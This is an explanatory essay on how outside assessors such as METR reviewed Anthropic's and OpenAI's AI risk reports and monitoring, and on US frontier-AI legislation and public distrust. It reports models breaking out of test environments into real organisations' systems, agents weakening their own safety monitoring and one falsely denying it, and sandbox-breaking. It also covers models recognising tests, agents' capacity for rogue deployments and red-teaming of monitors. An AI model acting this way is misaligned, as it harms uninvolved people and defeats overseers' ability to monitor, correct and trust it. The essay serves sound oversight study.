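Anthropic published its first risk report in October 2025, as practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company supplied an unredacted copy, an internal team's critique and sample data from earlier tests. METR also asked follow-up questions, such as how Anthropic had checked its monitors' accuracy and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

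METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low but disagreed with part of Anthropic's argument. These models can write out their reasoning before they act, and Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might still act on bad motives by something like instinct, without writing them down. It considered this unlikely and did not think it would create a significant risk in a model with such limited abilities.

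An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor problems. Anthropic revised its report in response, and the published review listed three significant and nine minor problems, some of them new. METR also compared the public text with the unredacted one and judged the redactions small and reasonable.

In March 2026 METR agreed that the risk from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but not negligible. This time, however, it doubted whether Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough. The model might have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anyone deciding whether to release a new model would not have that evidence.

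METR doubted the evidence behind Anthropic's February 2026 claim on automated research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and discovered that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a field of research.

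METR published two reviews of Anthropic's next risk report, dated August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", that is, a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

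The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out in November and drew on much more non-public data. The assessors agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement may matter more in practice than the agreement, because a company can tie precautions to a threshold, while a finding of low risk doesn't call for any action.

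### Tests of monitoring systems and models

METR has also examined some companies' systems directly, so it was not limited to what the writers of a risk report chose to include. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the company monitored its agents.

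The assessors asked whether these agents could begin a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human's knowledge or permission. They concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against security and monitoring. They expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Because the assessment was scheduled by date rather than by product launch, it covered models that the public had never used. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, so a regulator could not tell from the public report which of them took the most care.

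In early 2026 David Rein of METR spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its agents. METR (2026) reported that Rein found several new vulnerabilities and that Anthropic had since fixed some of them. None of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6.

From July 21 to August 11, Rein did similar work at OpenAI with Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they could read the company's code and internal documents, and that they interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They found gaps in the monitoring and gave OpenAI a 61-page private report.

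OpenAI widened the monitoring afterwards. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), it said it now monitors every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and every reinforcement learning run that trains such models. It also said it had repaired all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters noted in *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) that METR had not evaluated this claim. It is also unclear how much of the improvement the two visitors caused, since OpenAI was already changing the system while they were there.

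On August 4, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. It no longer gives models this access by default. The test exposed a serious problem, but it also caused trouble for people who had no part in it, so assessors' own safety practices need oversight too.

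### The incident Anthropic missed

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In each, a model meant to attack a simulated target broke into a real organisation's systems because somebody had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

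Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff came across a set that the agents had missed. Anthropic scanned these and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. The wider search supports Anthropic's view that such incidents were rare, but the first scan could have missed misbehavior that didn't involve the internet. Anthropic also relied on its own model to judge the flagged transcripts.

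Anthropic's staff found the overlooked set before METR had examined anything. They had to assemble evidence for someone else to read, and while doing so they noticed it was incomplete. This fits the theory that a developer behaves differently when it expects an inspection.

One case, reported by the company itself, is still weak evidence for the theory. Anthropic had already said in July that it would analyse the incidents further, and its staff might have found the missing transcripts anyway. METR also had little to do with finding the first three incidents, because Anthropic began looking after a competitor's disclosure. The prospect of an outside review probably brought the fourth incident to light sooner.

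The date of that incident also exposes a weakness in METR's own review. An assessor who receives everything a company knows can still miss problems the company has not noticed. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems two months before METR assessed the model in March, but Anthropic did not know this and so could not have told METR.

Anthropic revised its explanation of the incidents as well as its count of them. In July it had called them closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what a model wrote. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the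 evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blamed the model's recklessness and its bias towards explanations that let it continue.

Anthropic attributed the change to a more thorough analysis, and there is no evidence that METR prompted it. However, Anthropic has given METR the means to dispute the new account. Their agreement provides for an eight-week investigation, which they can extend, and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators.

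### What companies disclose about themselves

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so the public often learned of them months later. On October 20, OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

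The 19 cases are hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents performed and how carefully OpenAI looked for them. A developer that publishes no cases may have safer agents or may have checked less. Publishing cases can also make a company look worse than a rival that doesn't publish its own, which is one reason to take OpenAI's disclosures seriously as evidence.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Even if the breach did little harm, the delay weakens the case for relying on voluntary disclosure, because a government that doesn't know about a breach cannot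 check what was taken or warn the people concerned.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but limited them to activity from July 7 to July 13 and seven agreed questions. OpenAI had planned two days of on-site work, and invited the investigators back twice when the data proved insufficient. They could not question the model chiefly responsible. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

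The investigators could not read all the transcripts in the time they had, so they gave much of the work to OpenAI's models. OpenAI paid for the computing, which was worth about $400,000 at list prices. One of the models had played a small part in the incident. METR reports that an AI analyst summarised an agent's plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators caught that mistake but could not have reread everything, so other summaries may also have been too lenient.

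Anthropic has disclosed a failure that METR's earlier reviews had not covered. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters for blocking help with biological and chemical weapons did not run on conversations with the contractors who rate its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. METR reviewed Anthropic twice in that period, but both reviews concerned harmful actions by the models themselves. In its October 2025 review, METR noted that Anthropic's report did not try to cover help for novices making biological weapons. A favourable review is therefore no evidence about risks outside its scope, though a hurried reader could easily take it as a verdict on the whole company.

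### From discovery to lower risk

The evidence becomes weaker at each step from finding a problem to correcting it to reducing risk.

| Check | What came to light | What changed | Evidence that risk fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Weak arguments, insensitive tests, a miscounted answer | Mainly the reports | None directly |
| Three weeks at Anthropic | Vulnerabilities in monitoring | Anthropic repaired some | Likely, but nobody has measured it |
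| Three weeks at OpenAI | Gaps in monitoring | OpenAI widened coverage | Likely, but METR has not evaluated the repairs |
| Preparing material for METR | A fourth break-in by a Claude model | A far wider search, which found no others as severe | None directly |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 | Harmful actions in nine of 43 runs | The institute stopped giving models internet access as standard | Fewer harmful tests are likely, but the effect on models is disputed |

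It is well established that outside assessors find real problems. METR found them at both companies whose monitoring it attacked, and in the reasoning of every Anthropic report it reviewed. A typical visit may find less, because METR chose what to examine and a company would be less likely to publicise a visit that found nothing.

There is also reasonable evidence that companies fix problems outsiders find. The best example is OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the system now covers some of the agents' work that it used to leave out, and may detect misbehaviour that once went unseen. That would improve safety, but OpenAI is the only source for the description, and an outsider would have to test the system again to confirm it.

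After the break-ins, Anthropic isolated its test environments better, monitored them more closely and set new requirements for the partners who run tests for it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to a failure of operational security. Its researchers then checked whether newer safeguards would have caught them. They found that live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. A second kind of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's claims about being in a simulation.

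The newer models also behaved better when Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The drop was proportionally larger in a later test of sandbox-breaking, in which a model uses files or passwords from outside its permitted area. Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did it in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

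Even if the models did improve that much, outside assessment may have had little to do with it. Anthropic would presumably have retrained its models after the break-ins whether or not METR was going to assess them. No researcher has compared assessed developers with similar unassessed ones, and a simple comparison would mislead because companies that invite assessors may already be more careful. There were also many incidents, new laws and public criticisms in those months, any of which could have led to the same changes.

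A better study would be feasible if the companies agreed to it. An assessor could draw lots to decide which two of four developers to visit first. Before and after those visits, the assessor would plant the same kinds of misbehaviour in all four developers' systems and record the share that the monitors catch. If that share rose from 50% to 80% at the first two companies and from 50% to 60% at the other two, the visits would have added about 20 percentage points. Four companies are too few for a precise estimate, but even a rough one would improve on the present evidence.

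### Assessors who need an invitation

Every METR assessment described here depended on the developer's consent, and METR has openly described how this affected its work. In the four-company assessment, each company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also allowed redactions and mentioned them only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the core question.

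These omissions are understandable, because a company that feels mistreated can refuse the next visit. They also bias the public record slightly in the companies' favour. Each omission may be trivial, but readers cannot judge their combined effect.

The terms of outside review improved during 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review of the August risk report, although it made no cuts. It could redact non-public information from the November review, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected METR's findings. On October 15 Anthropic announced that METR staff would have access to its internal systems similar to that of employees (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). According to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the arrangement covers six people,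 who can use nearly the same tools as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

Critics doubt that better terms solve the problem. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. The essay also objects to a comparison by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with the supervisors who sit inside banks, because those supervisors answer to a regulator, while Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

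The charge of dependence is only partly convincing. An assessor who wanted mainly to please Anthropic would have been unlikely to publish that Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate, or that the company had miscounted a survey. But readers can see only the criticisms that METR chose to publish, and friendship may affect which suspicions an assessor pursues more than what it writes about them. The point about authority is stronger, because METR can tell the public that a model seems dangerous but cannot delay its release.

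### Models that suspect a test

Even an assessor with complete access and full independence would face the problem that a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, when tested, considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developer intends.

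A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes good results harder to interpret, including the fall in sandbox-breaking from 39% to 3.1%. The suspicion does not prove that the model changed its behaviour, but Anthropic said it made the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that the company's models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

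The two organisations that studied Mythos 5's behaviour in the British hacking exercise both found it the most aggressive model they tested, and both found that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Better training would mean the models are safer, but if they behaved better because they recognised the test, they might still do in ordinary use what they avoided in it.

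Researchers can partly separate the two explanations by hiding the signs of a test, or by adding such signs and seeing whether the model behaves better. In related experiments by Anthropic, Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. This finding is about what the model admitted, not what it did, but it is a reason to be careful with answers that a model gives under observation.

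### Agreement that risk is low

In October 2026, METR's reviewers thought that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. These views are compatible because they rest on different evidence. A model with bad aims poses little risk of catastrophe if it is not capable enough to carry them out, so an assessor can judge the risk to be low while knowing little about the model's aims.

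How much a clean test result should reassure an outsider depends on how often the tests would catch a problem. Suppose, hypothetically, that an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would expose such aims 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would expose them only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers it only to about 8%, though the developer could still truthfully report that its model had passed every test.

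Suppose a model with dangerous aims would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. With the weak tests, the overall risk would be about 0.08%. If a more capable successor had a 20% chance, the risk would rise to about 1.6% even with the same tests and results, because nearly all of the earlier safety would have come from the first model's limited ability.

METR's agreement therefore applies to particular models at a particular time. In October 2025 it accepted Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. Thirteen months later it thought that Anthropic's July models might have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. For future models, a finding of low risk will have to depend more on tests that can detect bad aims and on monitoring that can stop a capable model from acting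 on them, which were the parts of Anthropic's case that METR trusted least.

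## How public suspicion leads to laws or to deadlock

Outside assessors such as METR have no power to delay a model's release. A legislature can give a regulator that power, and public suspicion of AI companies ought to make legislators more willing to do so. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026, although most voters in both parties wanted stricter rules.

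### What people distrust

Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. In October, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator leans towards the Democrats, but most of the Republicans it polled also wanted more regulation. Millman (2026) described in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* a University of Southern California survey in which 76% thought the government was doing too little.

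| Survey | Date and sample | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC (Labow) | September 24–28, 2026; 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Navigator Research | October 2026 | Want more regulation of AI | 66% | 74% | 61% |
| USC (Millman) | October 2026; 2,980 adults | Government does too little to regulate AI | 76% | 86% | 68% |

None of these questions mentions the companies. Someone who thinks AI developers are honest and skilled but still fears the technology could give the answer in the table to every question.

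Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, described a CNBC survey that asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at only 35%. Sam Altman of OpenAI was distrusted by 69%, and Alex Karp of Palantir, the least trusted, by 81%. Palantir analyses data and is not a frontier developer, so some of this distrust may concern politics or wealth more than the safety of AI models.

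The CNBC question at least specifies a matter on which to trust someone, as Hardin's "A trusts B to do X" requires. *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), which YouGov asked Americans in November, does not. A person might give the leaders of AI companies a low rating because they seem dishonest or incompetent, or because they are rich. In Britain, about three in five people have an unfavourable view of the big AI companies, according to Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026). YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular there, yet both industries still do business.

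Many Americans also distrust the government. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said they trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than chose either party. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67% in the same poll disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. When Navigator let people choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, 33% chose a new federal agency and 21% chose AI companies.

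Many people who want more regulation also distrust the government. In the USC survey, 78% thought the government was doing too little to regulate data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Yet 59% said they did not trust the national government at all to act in society's best interest on data centres. At least 37% must have held both views, because the two percentages add up to 137.

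People can also want a law without voting on the issue. In Navigator's October survey, only 21% of people put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress, compared with 61% for inflation, though the AI share had tripled since December 2025. But in an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The two results are compatible, because a voter can care about AI when an interviewer mentions it and still rank five other issues higher.

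### Why distrustful people ask for more government

*Regulation and Distrust* (2010), by Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan and colleagues, combined international surveys of how much people trust each other with data on the number of steps needed to open a business. Countries with less trust regulated business more heavily. Distrustful people also wanted more state control than trusting people did, even in countries where people knew that officials were corrupt.

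In the model, people first become either civic or uncivic. Uncivic business owners pollute or cheat whenever nothing stops them. Everyone then votes on how strictly to regulate business. Officials come from the same population, so in an uncivic country many of them take bribes.

An invented example shows why voters might still choose regulation. Suppose each business creates $2 of value and an uncivic one also does $5 of harm to its neighbours. Under heavy regulation, delays and bribes reduce the value of each potential business to 20 cents. If 20% of owners are uncivic, the average unregulated business is worth $1 to society, and voters prefer to leave business alone. If half are uncivic, the average unregulated business costs society 50 cents, and voters prefer the 20 cents they get from corrupt regulation.

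Garen and Clark (2015), in *Trust and the Growth of Government*, explain that the model has two equilibria. In one, most people are civic and vote for little regulation, while in the other, most are uncivic and vote for heavy regulation. The second can last because heavy regulation creates opportunities for bribes, which make it profitable to be uncivic.

The evidence is a correlation across countries, and it mostly concerns how much people trust one another and how ordinary businesses are regulated, so it does not show that distrust of AI companies produces bad AI laws. It does suggest that strong public demand for a law is weak evidence that the law is good, because people may rationally prefer a clumsy or corrupt rule to none.

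Garen and Clark add lobbying in their own model, where politicians grant favours to interest groups in return for political support. Citizens who see this cooperate less with the government, which makes productive work less rewarding relative to seeking favours, so lobbying increases and trust falls again. They call this a "trust trap" because going back to the original policies may not restore trust. They did not test their theory on new data, and they assumed that favours to interest groups account for much of the growth of government. They published it in the journal of the Cato Institute, which favours small government.

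The mechanism is still a useful warning for AI. Voters who want "more regulation" rarely follow changes to a bill's penalties or definitions, while companies pay people to do so. After New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Voters who knew only that the state had regulated AI would not have noticed the change.

### From veto to law in California

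California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI failed even though the legislature supported it. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, with backing from the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. The state Senate passed the first version in May, 32 to 1.

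Opposition to the bill grew over the summer. Its opponents included Google, Meta, OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and eight California Democrats in Congress. In August Wiener accepted amendments, some of them at Anthropic's request, that removed a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and both houses passed it by wide margins. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

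Ro Khanna was one of the eight Democrats. Two years later he said, "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe" (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*). He may have changed his mind, or he may have already distrusted the companies in 2024 but thought this bill was a bad one. Either way, we can't tell from a legislator's distrust of an industry how he will vote on a particular rule for it.

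After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In their final report in June 2025, they favoured disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener based a smaller bill, SB 53, on those ideas. He left out the vetoed bill's compulsory audits, shutdown requirement and new liability for harm. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

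The second bill most likely succeeded because Wiener dropped the provisions that the companies and the governor most disliked. A change of party cannot explain the different outcome, since Democrats controlled both houses and the governor's office throughout. Public suspicion may have kept legislators working on the issue after the veto, but it was not enough to get the stricter version enacted. The following year, Illinois adopted the outside audit requirement that California had dropped. California's modest law may have made that easier by showing that developers could tolerate regulation, although Illinois legislators might have demanded audits anyway.

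### A federal bill with opponents on both sides

Federal pre-emption means a law passed by Congress overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters want it for AI because companies would otherwise have to follow many different sets of rules. In May 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) noted. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported a second attempt in November, which also failed. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

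In June 2026 two members of the House tried to combine pre-emption with federal safety rules. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to LawAI, an institute that studies AI and the law. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that she was motivated by the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cybersecurity. In this case, alarm about the technology helped to produce a compromise.

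Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, required audits of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* explains that, in return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years.

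House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The federal audits that were supposed to make pre-emption acceptable did not win over the people who most wanted regulation.

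Senators tried a stricter version of the same exchange. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and the government power to block unsafe models, while overriding state laws. By then, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Later that month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that Congress could plausibly pass only one measure before the November elections, a "relatively toothless" one on AI's electricity costs.

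VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* on December 2 that the renewed calls for regulation since mid-September had led to no new laws. Congress has therefore still not pre-empted the states, and developers must comply with California's law now and with New York's and Illinois's from January.

### How blockers narrow what can pass

George Tsebelis developed a theory of why governments fail to act. In *Veto Players* (2002), he defined a veto player as someone whose agreement is needed to change the law. A proposal passes only if every veto player prefers it to the current law.

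In this invented example, AI laws range in strictness from 0 to 10, the present law is at 2, and each veto player accepts any change that brings the law closer to the level it wants. A player who wants 5 would accept anything between 2 and 8, since 2 and 8 are equally far from 5. The last column shows what can pass if everyone down to that row has a veto.

| Veto player | Wants | Accepts | What can still pass |
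|---|---|---|---|
| House majority | 8 | Between 2 and 10 | Between 2 and 10 |
| Senators needed to reach 60 votes | 5 | Between 2 and 8 | Between 2 and 8 |
| President | 3 | Between 2 and 4 | Between 2 and 4 |
| Faction that wants looser rules | 1 | Between 0 and 2 | Nothing |

The first three all want a stricter law and could agree on one with a strictness of 3.5, but nothing can pass once the faction also has a veto. An extra veto can never make more laws possible, though it does not always make agreement harder. For example, someone who wanted a strictness of 6 would accept everything the others accept, so giving that person a veto would change nothing.

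The theory fits the American record fairly well. The three states with frontier AI laws each had one party in control of the legislature and the governor's office. Even under one-party control, California's governor vetoed SB 1047. In Congress, most bills need 60 of 100 senators to end debate, so a party with a narrow majority cannot pass them alone.

The November 2026 elections will change who holds these vetoes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 Senate seats. If they all agreed on an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to end debate. Trump, who opposes slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage, could still veto it. To override him, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

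Legislators on the same side can also block one another. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one because it would take work from their own committees. States may therefore act first. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, which removes some possible vetoes.

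### How distrust turns supporters into blockers

Distrust can lead people who already have a veto to use it against a bill whose aims they share. Suppose a federal bill would require audits and pre-empt state laws. A Democratic legislator values the audits at 10 if the government enforces them and at 0 if it does not, and she values the state laws at 6. If she thinks the chance of enforcement is 80%, the bill is worth 8 to her and she votes for it. At 50%, it is worth only 5, and she votes against it. She distrusts the companies equally in both cases, but her vote changes because she has less trust in the officials who would enforce the law.

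A bill can also lose votes because a company supports it. In October 2026 Anthropic proposed an AI safety bill that included federal pre-emption, which the company had broadly opposed. The bill also defined a catastrophic incident as one that caused at least 50 deaths. Curi reports that the proposal drew a backlash, that a senior Anthropic official then retreated from parts of it, and that the reversal made officials trust the company less.

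The criticism of the death threshold was partly about who had proposed it, since California's law has a similar one, though it also counts serious injuries. The criticism of pre-emption had more substance. Quartz (2026) reported that in June Anthropic had said state rules should stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposals. Anthropic told Curi that it still opposed pre-emption without rigorous federal rules. Legislators who saw the company propose pre-emption and then retreat could reasonably wonder which position it would defend in negotiations.

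OpenAI's position has changed too. Altman asked Congress to regulate AI in 2023, but in May 2025 he testified that his industry did not need it. In October 2026 Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, called OpenAI's latest proposals vague and said the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating AI. OpenAI replied that it had worked with both parties and with state governments.

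Politicians may also gain more from public anger than from compromise. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, told Curi that his party should "go on offense" over the AI industry's political spending and data centres. Republicans such as Senator Bernie Moreno have accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of spreading panic. A legislator who has told voters that AI companies are corrupt or hysterical takes a risk by voting for a bill those companies support, even one that would restrain them.

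### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

On November 30, 2026, Amodei asked Congress for binding rules on frontier developers. According to VandeHei and Allen, the rules would include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a new model to build the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government could have the power to block training or releases. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to control.

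Economic theory supports Sacks's argument. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Sacks described Amodei's requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and small companies may not be able to. If compliance cost $15 million a year, it would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if that revenue were $15 billion, but 30% if it were $50 million. Sacks added that the system would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. Large developers also employ most of the experts, so they could influence what counts as an adequate test even without seeking favours.

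Regulatory capture can occur without dishonesty, since Amodei may sincerely believe that the rules would prevent a disaster and they may still protect Anthropic from competitors. In the same essay, he describes a six-week delay before Anthropic began training its next model. The delay is evidence that he takes the danger seriously, but it has no bearing on whether the rules would protect Anthropic from competitors.

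Amodei's best argument is that a careful company cannot solve the problem alone, because competition gives every developer a reason to hurry. He wrote that the "only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Some of his proposals would hurt the leading companies most. A power to block training would mainly affect the developer about to train the most capable model, and a compulsory wait would give slower competitors time to catch up.

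Lawmakers could answer much of Sacks's objection with a revenue threshold. California, New York and Illinois impose their main duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million, for whom $15 million would be less than 3% of revenue. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and modify. If these models are dangerous enough to need the same audits, Congress must either impose the burden Sacks describes on their makers or leave part of the danger unregulated.

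Sacks's argument also has a gap. On September 29 the leading developers signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. If these companies are too self-interested to be trusted to advise on a law, they cannot be trusted to enforce their own promises either. Sacks could reply that competition disciplines them better than officials would. That may be true for product quality and prices, but competition gives a company little reason to protect people who are not its customers.

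Congress could address the charge of regulatory capture without rejecting the whole plan. It could apply the audits only to large developers, let an independent body write the tests, and bar evaluators for several years from taking jobs at companies they had examined. Anthropic's reaction to these changes would be evidence of its motives. The changes would remove much of what a company seeking protection from competitors had hoped to gain, but a company that wanted only safety would have little reason to oppose them.

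### Data centres as a target

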